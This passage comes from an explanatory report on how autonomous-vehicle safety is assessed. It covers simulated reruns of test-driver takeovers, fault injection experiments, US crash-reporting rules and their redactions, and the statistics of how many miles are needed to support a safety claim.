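Of the 17 contacts that could plausibly have injured someone, 13 happened only in simulation. The crash types also differed. Fourteen of the 18 real contacts were rear-end collisions, all with another vehicle hitting the Waymo car. Of the 29 simulated contacts, only two were rear-end collisions and 14 were angled, which is typical of intersections. A test driver can brake for a truck that ignores a stop sign but can do little about a car coming up from behind. The real crashes alone would therefore have given a misleading picture of what the cars might face without a driver.

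In nearly all the events, another road user had broken a rule or made a mistake. In the most severe, a simulated collision, a car turned left across the Waymo car's path. The Waymo car braked and slowed by 12 mph before the impact, but the collision still came close to S2 severity. Four other simulated contacts are harder to blame on one side. In these, a car behind tried to pass the Waymo car on the right while the Waymo car was slowing to turn right.

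More than 99.9% of Waymo's takeovers led to no simulated contact. This implies at least 27,000 takeovers, or one every 226 miles, a high number because Waymo included routine ones. In Google's earlier figures, 19% of takeovers led to a simulated contact, but Google had first selected the ones it considered relevant to safety. Comparing the two percentages therefore reveals little about whether the cars or the test drivers had improved. Both sets of results describe software from 2019 or earlier.

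### How much depends on the assumed reaction

A small change in the assumed reaction time can turn a miss into a contact. Suppose a test car and a car 20 meters behind it are both traveling at 15 m/s (34 mph), and the test car brakes at 6 m/s² until it stops. If the driver behind brakes just as hard after a delay of *t* seconds, that car travels 15*t* meters farther than the test car. It hits the test car if

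15*t* > 20, or *t* > 1.33 seconds.

With a delay of 1.2 seconds, the car behind stops two meters short of the test car, but with a delay of 1.5 seconds it hits the test car at about 12 mph. Real drivers' delays vary by more than this 0.3-second difference, depending on whether they are looking at the road.

Waymo's model produced a single reaction for each situation. Schwall and colleagues acknowledged that some of their simulated contacts might never have happened, and that some misses might have been crashes if the other driver had been distracted. They suggested that future versions could assign probabilities instead. The problem is common to this kind of simulation. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) cites a 2017 study by Bärgman, Boda and Dozza, which found that the choice of driver model greatly affected the estimated benefit of driver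 assistance.

In one case, Waymo's engineers chose the other driver's reaction themselves. A car came toward the Waymo car at night on the wrong side of the road. In the simulation, the Waymo car stopped and the other car hit it at 29 mph, because the engineers assumed that its driver was too impaired or tired to react. That was reasonable given how the person was driving, but if the engineers had assumed even a late swerve, there could have been no collision to count.

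The method could also miss contacts, because the reaction model applies only after the simulated car overlaps with someone's recorded position. If another driver swerved in response to the takeover, the simulation would keep the swerve and might show no contact.

Outsiders could not check any of this, because the reaction models were proprietary and Waymo ran the simulations itself. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company used closed-course tests to check that its simulator represented the car accurately. Those tests help with the second and third steps, but they can't show how a stranger on a public road would have reacted. Waymo considered neither simulation nor real driving sufficient to decide whether a car was ready.

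*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested such reaction models in 2,636 traffic scenarios where the AV departs from its recorded path in a way that should make others react. When the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, the AV collided in 83% of the scenarios. The best traffic model reduced the number of vehicles that hit the AV through their own fault from 0.98 per scenario to 0.14.

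That is still about one such collision in seven scenarios, although the researchers had chosen conflicts that reasonable driving could avoid. Three of the models produced only about 0.01 collisions per scenario when they controlled the AV as well as the other traffic. A simulator can therefore imitate recorded traffic very well even if its simulated cars react badly to a car that does something new.

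Companies have also begun to use world models, which generate the sensor data as well as the traffic. Waymo (2026) announced one that can start from a real event and continue it with artificial camera and lidar images. Such a model can produce a realistic video that shows the wrong outcome. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested two other world models using a conventional simulator, which let them run the same scene twice with different actions by the AV. The models received the recording only up to the change of action. In one example, a car that should have emerged from a side street never appeared in the generated video.

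In a rerun of a takeover, this could remove the car that the test driver braked for. The researchers recovered much of the missing detail by giving the models the later part of the recording, but only for the first second or so, before other people would have had time to react. There is no recording to compare longer reactions with. *ReactDrive* (2026) had people judge which simulated reactions were more plausible, and they preferred its model in 96% of comparisons. A plausible reaction may still differ from what the actual driver would have done.

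### Sorting takeovers automatically

In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a driving program on its own failures and discard "casual" takeovers, which contain no failure to learn from. To separate the two, their method checks whether anyone near the car had behaved in a way that the program had rarely encountered, rather than predicting whether a crash would have followed.

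A model trained on past drives generates 1,000 positions that each nearby road user might reach one second later. If the real position has an estimated probability below 0.01%, that road user's behavior counts as unusual. The method works backward from the takeover to find when the unusual behavior began. If it finds no unusual behavior, it classifies the takeover as casual.

The method classified 2,221 of 2,400 test frames as casual, or 92.5%. When the researchers considered only road users within 20 meters, the share rose to 99.7%. They sampled these frames from normal driving, not from real takeovers, and assumed that a takeover at any of those moments would have been casual. The test shows that the method seldom raises a false alarm in ordinary traffic, but a program that called every takeover casual would have scored 100%. The researchers gave examples in which the method correctly picked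 out a pedestrian who sped up or a car that cut in, but they did not report how often it recognized justified takeovers.

A takeover can also be necessary when no one else behaves unusually. In another test, the researchers placed garbage on a simulated road, and a simulated driver stopped for it because the driving system had not recognized it as an obstacle. The method found no fault in the driving program's decisions in 568 of 600 frames. That was correct for the researchers' purpose, because the failure was in perception rather than planning. But a regulator who used the method to remove needless takeovers would have removed these necessary ones too.

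When Zhou and colleagues began the training scenarios at the moment of takeover, the driving program hardly improved, because the mistake had usually happened earlier. A simulation that starts at the takeover can estimate whether a crash would have followed, but it may leave out the decision that put the car in danger.

### Causing faults on purpose

Reruns cover only the situations that test cars happened to encounter. With fault injection, engineers choose which fault to introduce and when. They might corrupt a number in the computer, drop camera images or make the software lose track of a pedestrian, and then compare the drive with a fault-free one.

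In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) injected faults into driving systems from NVIDIA and Baidu. The team came from NVIDIA and the University of Illinois and included some of the researchers behind the 2018 field study. They started with about 5,000 random faults over several weeks. None caused a hazard, which they defined as coming within one meter of an obstacle ahead or crossing out of the lane.

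The systems recalculated their commands several times a second, so a correct value soon replaced a wrong one. They also combined data from several sensors and smoothed the commands to the throttle, brakes and steering. At most moments, the car had enough room to recover. About 7% of the faults injected into the graphics processor crashed or froze the driving software, but the researchers assumed that a backup system would handle those failures.

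To find the dangerous faults, they calculated a safety margin:

δ = d_safe − d_stop

Here d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. A fault is critical if it changes δ from positive to zero or negative. The researchers trained a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the variables in the driving system affect one another, on simulated drives with and without faults. For each moment of a normal drive, the network predicted how each of 41 faults would change the car's motion and therefore δ. The researchers then ran only the faults it predicted to be critical in the full simulator.

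One example shows how the timing of a fault can affect whether a car crashes. A car on a highway was traveling at 33.5 m/s (75 mph) when another vehicle cut in and reduced the car's margin from 20 meters to 2. A fault then raised the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car crashed. With the original 20-meter margin, it might have had time to brake.

In three simulated drives with Baidu's system, the network identified 561 critical faults in less than four hours, and 460 of them (82%) caused hazards in the simulator. The critical faults came from 68 of the 7,200 moments tested, mostly when a pedestrian first appeared, the car began to brake, or the car was turning.

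Jha and colleagues calculated that their method was 3,690 times faster than trying every fault, which they estimated would take 615 days. But the 615 days cover only one of the three drives, and they left out the 54 hours the simulator needed to run the chosen faults. Correcting for both gives a factor of about 760, or two and a half days instead of five years.

### What injected faults show about resilience

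Fault injection can answer questions that Nissan's entry about its frozen software module left open. Engineers could freeze the same module in heavy traffic and on an empty road, and check each time whether a backup took over. Road logs don't allow this comparison, because the test driver ends the event by taking control, and the same fault may never happen again in similar traffic.

The whole system also needs testing. Earlier studies of perception networks alone found that up to 20% of faults corrupted the output, but such errors rarely mattered in the complete systems that Jha and colleagues tested. Component tests can also be too optimistic because they may miss how an error spreads, a problem that *Argus* (2025) cites from earlier work.

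In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) reported tests of driving software running on the kind of small computer a vehicle might carry, connected to a simulator. This setup includes delays and hardware errors that simulation alone can miss. The table shows how often a research driving system completed three maneuvers when it lost some of its camera images.

| Maneuver | 1% of images lost | 2% | 5% | 10% |
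|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following another vehicle | 99.6% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Turning | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

The same fault barely affected the system when it was following another vehicle but made it fail almost half the time when it was overtaking. If a disengagement report listed only "camera fault", a reader could not tell which of these cases had occurred.

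Yuan and Kurdahi also trained a language model to write such tests. They estimated that this would cut preparation time by a factor of 72. The model's tests reproduced the general pattern but somewhat overstated the system's robustness, giving a 62% success rate for overtaking when 10% of the images were lost.

None of these numbers is a failure rate for real roads. In simplified form,

hazards per mile = faults per mile × probability that a fault causes a hazard.

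Fault injection can help to estimate the probability of a hazard, but only if engineers choose faults and traffic situations in realistic proportions. The Bayesian method was designed to find the most dangerous ones. The 82% is the share of faults that led to hazards among those the network had already picked as dangerous. The 460 hazards are 0.16% of all 295,200 combinations of fault and moment. Even that figure isn't an estimate of the probability on real roads, because it gives every combination equal weight, and because in these drives no car followed the AV and the AV never changed lanes.

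The injected faults may also differ from real ones. Jha and colleagues flipped one or two bits at a time in the graphics processor, while *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports that fewer than 40% of the bit-flip errors in its tests of a graphics processor affected a single bit. Jha and colleagues also assumed that error correction protected the computer's memory. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) instead treats memory errors as a serious risk for driver assistance, and searches for the bits and moments where an error would do the most harm.

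Only field data can show how many faults occur per mile. California's new reports of system failures, combined with test mileage, could provide part of this rate, but they cover only malfunctions that led a test driver to take over. They will omit random faults that the system tolerates without anyone noticing, like most of those in the 2019 experiments.

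## What crash reports record and what they leave out

Companies have less freedom to decide what counts as a crash than what counts as a disengagement, because a test driver can take over as a precaution, while a collision usually leaves damage and a second party who knows about it. California's DMV has collected crash reports since 2014 and NHTSA since 2021. The reports are fairly reliable on which vehicle hit which but less so on the cause, because the company responsible for the AV writes the account and may withhold parts of it from the public. Since June 2025, the federal rules have exempted many minor rear-end collisions, which used to make up much of the data.

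### The California and federal rules

California's testing rules gave companies ten days to report any collision that caused injury, death or even slight damage. The form had standard fields and a written narrative. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) reports that the DMV added weather, lighting and road surface to the form in 2017. According to the California State Assembly, the reporting requirement applied only to test vehicles until April 2026, but companies reported crashes of deployed vehicles anyway.

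NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the federal reporting rules for about 100 named companies. These include makers of Level 2 driver assistance, who have to report only the more serious crashes. A company must report a qualifying crash on a public road if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it, even if a human took over at the last second. A vehicle can also count as "involved" without touching anything, if its braking or steering contributed to someone else's collision.

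The version that took effect on June 16, 2025 changed the triggers and deadlines for AVs as follows:

| What happened in the crash | Before | Since June 16, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to a hospital for treatment | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days |
| It involved a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or similar road user | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days, but only if a vehicle struck that person |
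| An airbag deployed or a vehicle needed towing | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Anything less serious | Monthly report, whatever the damage | Monthly report if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the AV struck something or was the only vehicle involved |

The deadlines run from the day the company learns of the crash. NHTSA also stopped requiring duplicate reports from a car's maker and its operator, or blank reports for months without a crash. NHTSA justified the changes in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) by noting that the one-day deadline had forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. In May 2026, after reviewing fourteen public comments, the agency kept the order unchanged but said it plans to make it a permanent regulation (NHTSA's *Agency Information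 Collection Activities* (2026)).

The $1,000 threshold probably matters most for research. NHTSA said it designed the limits to filter out many cases in which another vehicle hit a stationary AV. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined an earlier sample of 736 federal crash reports, from July 2021 to December 2024, in *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's figures on Waymo. In half of the reports (368), the AV was stationary and the crash was too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. Some of these crashes would still be reportable today, because an AV's exposed sensors are expensive and even a light bump can cause more than $1,000 in damage.

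California adopted the federal definitions in April 2026 and stopped recording every minor collision. If a robotaxi in paid service brakes unnecessarily on a street with a 30 mph limit, and the car behind taps its bumper and does $600 of damage, the company no longer has to report the collision to either the state or the federal agency. California's new hard-braking reports won't include the braking either, because they cover only test vehicles on roads with limits of at least 35 mph.

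### What the reported crashes look like

Favarò and colleagues described the first 26 AV crashes in California, from 2014 to March 2017, and found mostly rear-end collisions at low relative speeds. Song and colleagues later analyzed 168 California crashes in which the AV was driving itself until impact or until a disengagement just before it. According to the California State Assembly, which cites a later study of crashes at intersections, 58% of AV crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions.

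| Sample | Years | Crashes | Share that were rear-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favarò and colleagues, California | 2014–2017 | 26 | the most common type |
| Song and colleagues, California | 2015–2019 | 168 | 62% |
| Study cited by the California State Assembly | 2018–2022 | — | 58% |
| Teoh and colleagues, United States | 2021–2024 | 736 | 36% |

The lower share in the last row may reflect differences between the studies rather than AVs getting better at avoiding rear-end crashes. Teoh and colleagues covered more cities and put crashes involving reversing vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists into separate categories. For comparison, rear-end collisions made up 31% of human drivers' police-reported crashes on non-freeway roads in the same areas as Waymo's driverless cars.

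Most reported crashes injured nobody. Song and colleagues found injuries in 20 of their 168 cases, or 12%. According to the California State Assembly, companies have reported two deaths and 218 injury crashes to NHTSA since 2021, out of more than 2,000 AV crashes in California, Arizona and Texas alone. Of the injury crashes, 183 involved only minor injuries.

In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Nature Communications, 2024), Abdel-Aty and Ding compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles in similar circumstances. They concluded that vehicles with automated driving systems were less likely to crash than human-driven vehicles in most situations, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely when turning.

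The sample contains only crashes and no uneventful miles, so the study offers some evidence about the mix of AV crashes but can't support conclusions about how likely a crash is. Suppose human drivers crash four times per million miles both by day and at dusk, while AVs crash 0.8 times by day and four times at dusk. If both drive the same share of their miles at dusk, the odds that a given crash happened at dusk rather than by day are five times as high for the AVs. Yet the AVs are no more likely than human drivers to crash at dusk, and they're much safer by day. A high ratio could also arise because AVs drive a larger share of their miles at dusk.

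### Takeovers that ended in a crash

Song and colleagues provide a rare chance to compare crash reports with disengagement reports. They turned each crash narrative into a chain of two to five coded events, such as "AV stops", "other vehicle passes on the right" and "other vehicle hits AV". They measured the difference between two chains by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, and sorted similar chains into seven groups. The last column below comes from adding up the chains in each group that include a disengagement.

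| Typical course of events | Crashes | With a disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| The AV stopped and another vehicle hit it | 57 | 1 |
| The AV slowed or someone merged nearby, often followed by a disengagement, and another vehicle hit the AV | 35 | 25 |
| Another vehicle hit the AV as it moved forward or accelerated | 31 | 2 |
| The AV yielded and another vehicle hit it | 15 | 4 |
| The AV stopped, moved off and often stopped again before another vehicle hit it | 13 | 0 |
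| The AV hit another vehicle or an object | 9 | 9 |
| Another vehicle hit the AV as it turned left | 8 | 0 |
| **Total** | **168** | **41** |

The first group includes one more crash in which the AV hit another vehicle, so AVs hit something in only ten of these crashes. Nine of the ten followed a disengagement, so a person was probably driving at the moment of impact. The automation may have left the driver with no good option, or the driver may have made matters worse. The chains don't show which happened, but they do show that the software was not necessarily driving when the test data record an AV hitting another car.

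The researchers matched the 41 disengagements to the companies' disengagement reports where they could. They attributed 19 to the test driver's caution, 16 to a reckless road user, three to an unwanted movement by the AV, two to planned tests and one to a driver's error. They traced none to a perception, hardware or software fault, whereas researchers attribute most disengagements in general to the driving system.

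But the contrast depends heavily on the labels. An AV that makes an unwanted movement has presumably had a fault. "Caution" describes why the driver acted, but not what the AV did to cause concern. In 16 of the 41 cases the AV had slowed before the disengagement, and Song and colleagues suggest that some drivers took over because they were uncomfortable with the car's behavior. Under the Illinois group's categories, the 16 cases involving reckless road users might also have counted as perception faults. The safest reading is that the companies did not describe a technical fault in these cases, though there may have been one.

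Some of the 41 takeovers shortly before a collision were missing from the disengagement reports. Song and colleagues do not say how many. The omissions may have been legitimate, since companies did not have to report planned disengagements, but a takeover so close to a collision is hard to dismiss as routine. Crash reports are one of the few sources that reveal such omissions.

In 68% of these cases, the collision was the next event after the disengagement. The researchers looked only at crashes, which excluded every takeover that prevented one, so this figure does not mean that takeovers usually fail. The 41 cases are few compared with the 159,840 disengagements in Boggs and colleagues' data to November 2018, a ratio of less than one in 3,800. Song and colleagues also cite an earlier estimate by Favarò's group that one disengagement in 178 led to a crash. At that rate, the 5,326 disengagements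 in the group's database would have led to about 30 crashes, but only six of the 26 crashes the group had listed by March 2017 followed a takeover. The estimate therefore seems to count every crash as the result of a disengagement, as Banerjee and colleagues did.

### Whether a rear-end collision clears the AV

Other road users hit the AV in 92% of the crash sequences that Song and colleagues studied. The driver behind is normally responsible for keeping a safe distance, which may determine who pays for the damage. But the AV may still have contributed to the crash, for example by braking hard when nothing was in its way. A gap that is long enough when the car ahead slows gently can be too short when it stops suddenly.

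The label "rear-end" can leave out which vehicle hit the other. Boggs, Wali and Khattak found in a 2020 study that AVs driving themselves were more likely to have rear-end crashes than AVs driven manually but, according to Song and colleagues, did not specify whether the AV was in front or behind.

Teoh and colleagues judged which vehicle struck the other separately from which one was the main contributor to the crash. Among 53 rear-end crashes that were possibly serious enough to report to the police, the AV struck the other vehicle in three (about 6%) but was probably the main contributor in seven (13%). So in at least four crashes, the AV was probably the main contributor even though the other vehicle ran into it. The true number could be higher, because the researchers worked from the companies' own narratives, and a company has little reason to volunteer that its car braked unnecessarily.

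Sorting crashes only by which vehicle hit the other can hide an autonomous vehicle's part in causing them. NHTSA investigated Cruise after complaints that its cars braked hard without good reason, leading other drivers to hit them from behind. Sorting those crashes this way would have attributed them to the drivers behind. The agency closed the investigation in August 2024, after Cruise had issued a software recall to correct the problem, according to the California State Assembly.

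It would also be wrong to blame every such crash on the AV. In 35% of the sequences that Song and colleagues studied, the AV was yielding to someone before the collision, and a car should brake for a pedestrian. Human drivers also get hit from behind. If needless braking were a serious problem across Waymo's fleet, we would expect other drivers to run into its cars unusually often per mile. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers ran into Waymo's cars about 40% less often per mile than into human-driven cars, although the margin of error just includes no difference.

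An investigator deciding an individual case would need to know how hard the AV braked and why. The federal form has fields for the vehicle's speed and movement before the crash, but an explanation of the braking would normally appear only in the narrative, if the company included it and left it public.

### What companies may redact

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the name of the software version, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative. For the narrative, they must mark the exact confidential words and submit a justification. The agency's chief counsel can refuse the request, but the text stays out of the public files until the counsel decides, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. NHTSA itself removes personal information, the day of the crash and the last six digits of the vehicle's identification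 number.

Nearly all the narratives that Teoh and colleagues read contained redactions, and companies had removed some entirely. Two cases were so incomplete that the researchers could not judge how serious the crash was. Consumer Reports (2026) accepted that some technical details could be trade secrets, but argued that companies should rarely, if ever, be able to withhold the description of a crash on a public road. This is a reasonable distinction, since the other driver, any witnesses and the police may already know what happened. Redacting the operational design domain can matter as much, because readers then can't tell whether a system failed on a road it was designed for or was driving somewhere it should never have been.

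Tesla's reports show how much the public account can vary even within one company. In September 2026, one of its robotaxis drove over a pothole at about 29 mph near a work zone in Dallas with two riders on board, one of whom later said they had sought medical care. These details appear in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, a third-party registry entry based on the federal report. For two fatal crashes, however, Tesla redacted the reasons its cars had been standing in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, as Popa (2026) reported in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*. Those cars had Level 2 systems, so the crashes are not evidence about the safety of Tesla's robotaxis, but the same confidentiality rules apply to both kinds of report.

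Companies also fill in the ordinary fields differently. In the reports up to 2024, Waymo entered "none" for the type of operator in 372 crashes, although its cars can get help from remote assistants. Cruise, whose cars were also driverless, marked 112 crashes as involving someone remote. A reader who relied on this field would wrongly conclude that only Cruise's cars had human help. In July 2026 Tesla classified one of its crashes as a remote-operator collision, according to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*. Teoh and colleagues have asked NHTSA to separate remote driving from remote advice, because the remote person may have been steering the car or only answering a question.

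### Miles, near misses and severity

The federal reports don't include fleet sizes or miles driven. NHTSA warns that a company may report more crashes than another because it runs more cars or learns of more of its crashes. Without mileage, the public also can't check a company's claims about its crash rate. In May 2026 the agency opened an investigation of Avride, a company testing AVs in Texas, after identifying 16 crashes. Avride's cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to stop for slow or stationary ones, and hit objects partly blocking the lane. The company replied that its incidents had become steadily rarer relative to its mileage. In August Avride recalled the software in 223 vehicles, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*.

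The Avride case suggests that regulators can use crash reports to find a defect without knowing the crash rate, because several similar crashes can be enough to justify a closer look. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for this purpose, not a program for comparing rates. Estimating crashes per mile requires mileage data from another source, and Teoh and colleagues could make that estimate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage.

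Crash reports leave out near misses. In 2026 NHTSA declined to make companies report them, or cases in which the automation avoided a collision, because of the extra work involved. An AV that runs a red light through an empty junction therefore leaves no crash report, although the same error in traffic could kill someone.

Severity is also hard to compare. The federal injury scale runs from none to fatal but does not correspond directly to the one police use, and "minor damage" can mean a scratch or a bent panel. The federal data list the pothole crash in Dallas as a collision with a fixed object and a minor injury with hospitalization, which could equally describe a car hitting a wall. Teoh and colleagues had to read the narratives to sort such cases. They first reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, then excluded about a quarter of those because the event was not a crash, did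 not happen on a public road, or happened while a person was driving. In one excluded incident, a parking gate arm had struck the AV.

Of the remaining 736, 22% were possibly serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case, but their judgments depended on how the companies had described the damage. The researchers called the method unsustainable as fleets grow. Companies reported 927 crashes in the year to June 2026, and NHTSA expects about 5,400 AV crash reports a year.

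A crash can also go unreported because the company has not heard about it. This is probably rare with robotaxis, which send data to their operators, but it is a problem for privately owned cars with driver assistance. According to Consumer Reports, Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio involving its BlueCruise system from a social media post two weeks later. It learned of another in Philadelphia after a month, when federal investigators called. Ford collected data to evaluate the system but had not set up that collection to detect crashes.

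Even when a company reports a crash promptly, its narrative may be the only detailed account. A second account can matter a great deal, as it did after Cruise's October 2023 crash, when regulators found that the company had not told them everything. Teoh and colleagues found signs of police involvement in 68% of the crashes they considered serious enough to report, but in only 16% of those they considered too minor, so most of the minor crashes apparently had no police account to compare with the company's.

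## How many miles a safety claim needs

Even a complete record of a company's crashes is weak evidence of safety if its cars have not driven far. Americans drive about 90 million miles for each death on their roads, so a small fleet could go for years without killing anyone and still be more dangerous than ordinary traffic. A company would need about 275 million miles without a death to show that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers, and billions to measure a modest improvement. Evidence from outside the road tests can reduce the miles needed, but only if it is already strong. Comparing rates of minor crashes takes far fewer miles because those crashes are much more common.

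### Crashes as random events

Nobody can predict which mile will contain a crash. If every mile carries the same small risk and one crash doesn't affect the next, the number of crashes follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k crashes in n miles) = e^(−λn) × (λn)^k / k!

Here λ is the true crash rate per mile, and λn is the expected number of crashes in n miles. Chance has a large effect when that number is small. If it is four, a fleet has a 9% chance of having one crash or none and a 5% chance of having eight or more.

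If a fleet has x crashes in n miles, the best estimate of its rate is x/n. With more than about 30 crashes, the 95% confidence interval around that estimate is roughly

(x ± 1.96√x) / n.

The margin of error in a crash rate is about 20% with 100 crashes and 2% with 10,000. Halving it takes four times as many crashes, and therefore about four times as many miles.

With no crashes at all, this formula gives a rate of zero and no margin of error, which is clearly wrong. Statisticians instead look for the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

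e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/n, or about 3/n.

If a fleet has driven without a death, the upper 95% limit on its death rate is three divided by the miles driven, a formula known as the rule of three. After 30 million miles without a death, for example, the limit is 10 deaths per 100 million miles, about nine times the rate for human drivers.

The 95% means that a car with a rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record, not that the car has a 95% chance of being safe enough.

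### The 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, worked out how far a company would have to drive to support a given claim. They took the US death rate for 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles, as the limit:

n = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) = 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. Waymo's driverless cars had covered 200 million miles by February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), but they drove most of them while running a public service. Kalra and Paddock asked what a company could show before releasing its cars.

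The test is also hard to pass. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles, so it has only a 5% chance of driving that far without one. A car twice as safe has a 22% chance, and even one ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time.

Measuring the death rate takes many more miles than putting an upper limit on it. At 95% confidence, a margin of error of 20% requires data on about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If the cars' true death rate is 20% below the human one, 5 billion miles would give an even chance of showing that they are safer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an 80% chance would require 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving by the same 100 cars.

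The required distance depends heavily on how much safer the cars are. The first two rows below are Kalra and Paddock's results. Their formula is unreliable when the expected number of deaths is small, so the last two rows come from an exact Poisson calculation.

| True death rate compared with human drivers | Miles for an 80% chance of showing an improvement |
|---|---|
| 5% lower | 215 billion |
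| 20% lower | 11 billion |
| 50% lower | 1.8 billion |
| 80% lower | 0.6 billion |

### Current rates and common crashes

The US death rate rose to 1.38 per 100 million miles in 2021 and fell back to 1.10 in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). At the 2025 rate, the required distance would fall from 275 million miles to 272 million. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would require 294 million miles, but the rate is usually lower in the first half than in the second.

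The table repeats the calculation for less serious events. It uses the 2025 rate for deaths and 2024 totals for crashes. The crash totals come from NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), except the one in the last row, which is a National Safety Council (NSC) estimate that includes unreported crashes.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one to show a rate no worse | Miles to measure that rate to within 20% |
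|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.10 | 272 million | 8.7 billion |
| Crash with a nonfatal injury | 51 | 5.9 million | 189 million |
| Police-reported crash | 188 | 1.6 million | 51 million |
| Any crash, reported or not | 398 | 0.75 million | 24 million |

A company with a modest test fleet could learn a good deal about the fleet's crash rate, provided that it counts the same kinds of crashes that the national statistics include.

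The number of miles needed for a claim about deaths also depends on what counts as one event. The 36,297 fatal crashes of 2024 involved about 55,600 vehicles, or 1.69 vehicles per 100 million miles driven. If a company counts every fatal crash its cars are in, including those in which someone else hit them, this rate is the fairer limit, and 177 million miles would be enough.

### Counting evidence from outside the road tests

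Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out everything engineers knew about the car before road testing. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, used Bayesian statistics to include it. In a Bayesian analysis, an assessor starts with a "prior", a probability for each possible death rate, and updates it with the test results.

Road tests produce few deaths or none, so the result depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify a precise probability for every possible fatality rate. Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor. In the researchers' example, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the car already meets an engineering goal ε, and the lowest rate any car could achieve. The method then considers every prior consistent with these statements and uses the one that gives the least confidence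 in the car's safety.

For a test without deaths, their result simplifies to

n = [ln(c/(1 − c)) − ln(θ/(1 − θ))] / (p − ε),

where p is the death rate the company wants to rule out and c is the confidence it needs. Zhao and colleagues set p at the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, ε at one hundredth of that, and c at 95%. An assessor who is 90% confident in the goal beforehand needs only 69 million miles. One who is 10% confident needs 476 million, far more than Kalra and Paddock's figure. At 50%, the formula gives 273 million, almost the same as theirs.

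Fewer miles are needed only because of the assessor's prior confidence in the vehicle's safety. In the favorable case, 69 million miles of driving raise confidence in human-level safety only from 90% to 95%. Whether the lower mileage is acceptable depends on what justified the initial 90%.

Zhao and colleagues suggested several kinds of evidence. A car might have a simple backup that brings it to a safe stop without using machine learning, so that engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The assessor could then check how many similar systems, verified the same way, had turned out to have no dangerous faults. Simulated driving without failures could add confidence. But 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers is a very strong belief, and the researchers acknowledged that more work was needed on how to support such beliefs.

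The method helps little when the company's claim is close to its engineering goal. As p approaches ε, the denominator approaches zero and the required distance grows without limit. No amount of driving can support a claim stronger than the goal.

A single death also removes the advantage. It raises the conventional requirement from 275 million miles to 435 million. For the same claim with 90% prior confidence, the researchers' general formula gives an increase from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The worst prior is now one in which a car that meets the goal would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that this car doesn't meet it.

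In a message that Jones (2025) quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Lorenzo Strigini, one of the researchers, wrote that RAND's conclusion is right if distance without accidents is the only evidence. Strigini also named the conclusion's main assumption, "invariance in a system and the way it is used".

### New software and different roads

Test cars rarely meet that assumption, because companies keep changing the software. A company that replaced its software every 10 million miles would use more than 25 versions to reach 275 million miles. The latest version's miles alone would show only that its death rate was below 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate.

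Miles driven by earlier versions still provide some evidence about a new version, since it usually has much in common with the old one. But a falling failure rate over many versions does not guarantee that the latest is an improvement, and a serious new fault may not show up until the next failure.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the old record can carry over. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the claim above, and the company then releases version B. The extra miles depend on how confident the assessor is that B is no more dangerous than A:

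- At 100%, B needs no further miles.
- At 99%, it needs about 19 million.
- At 80%, it needs about 170 million.

The last figure is more than version A needed from the start. The assessor had 90% confidence that A met the engineering goal, but believes only that B is probably no worse than A.

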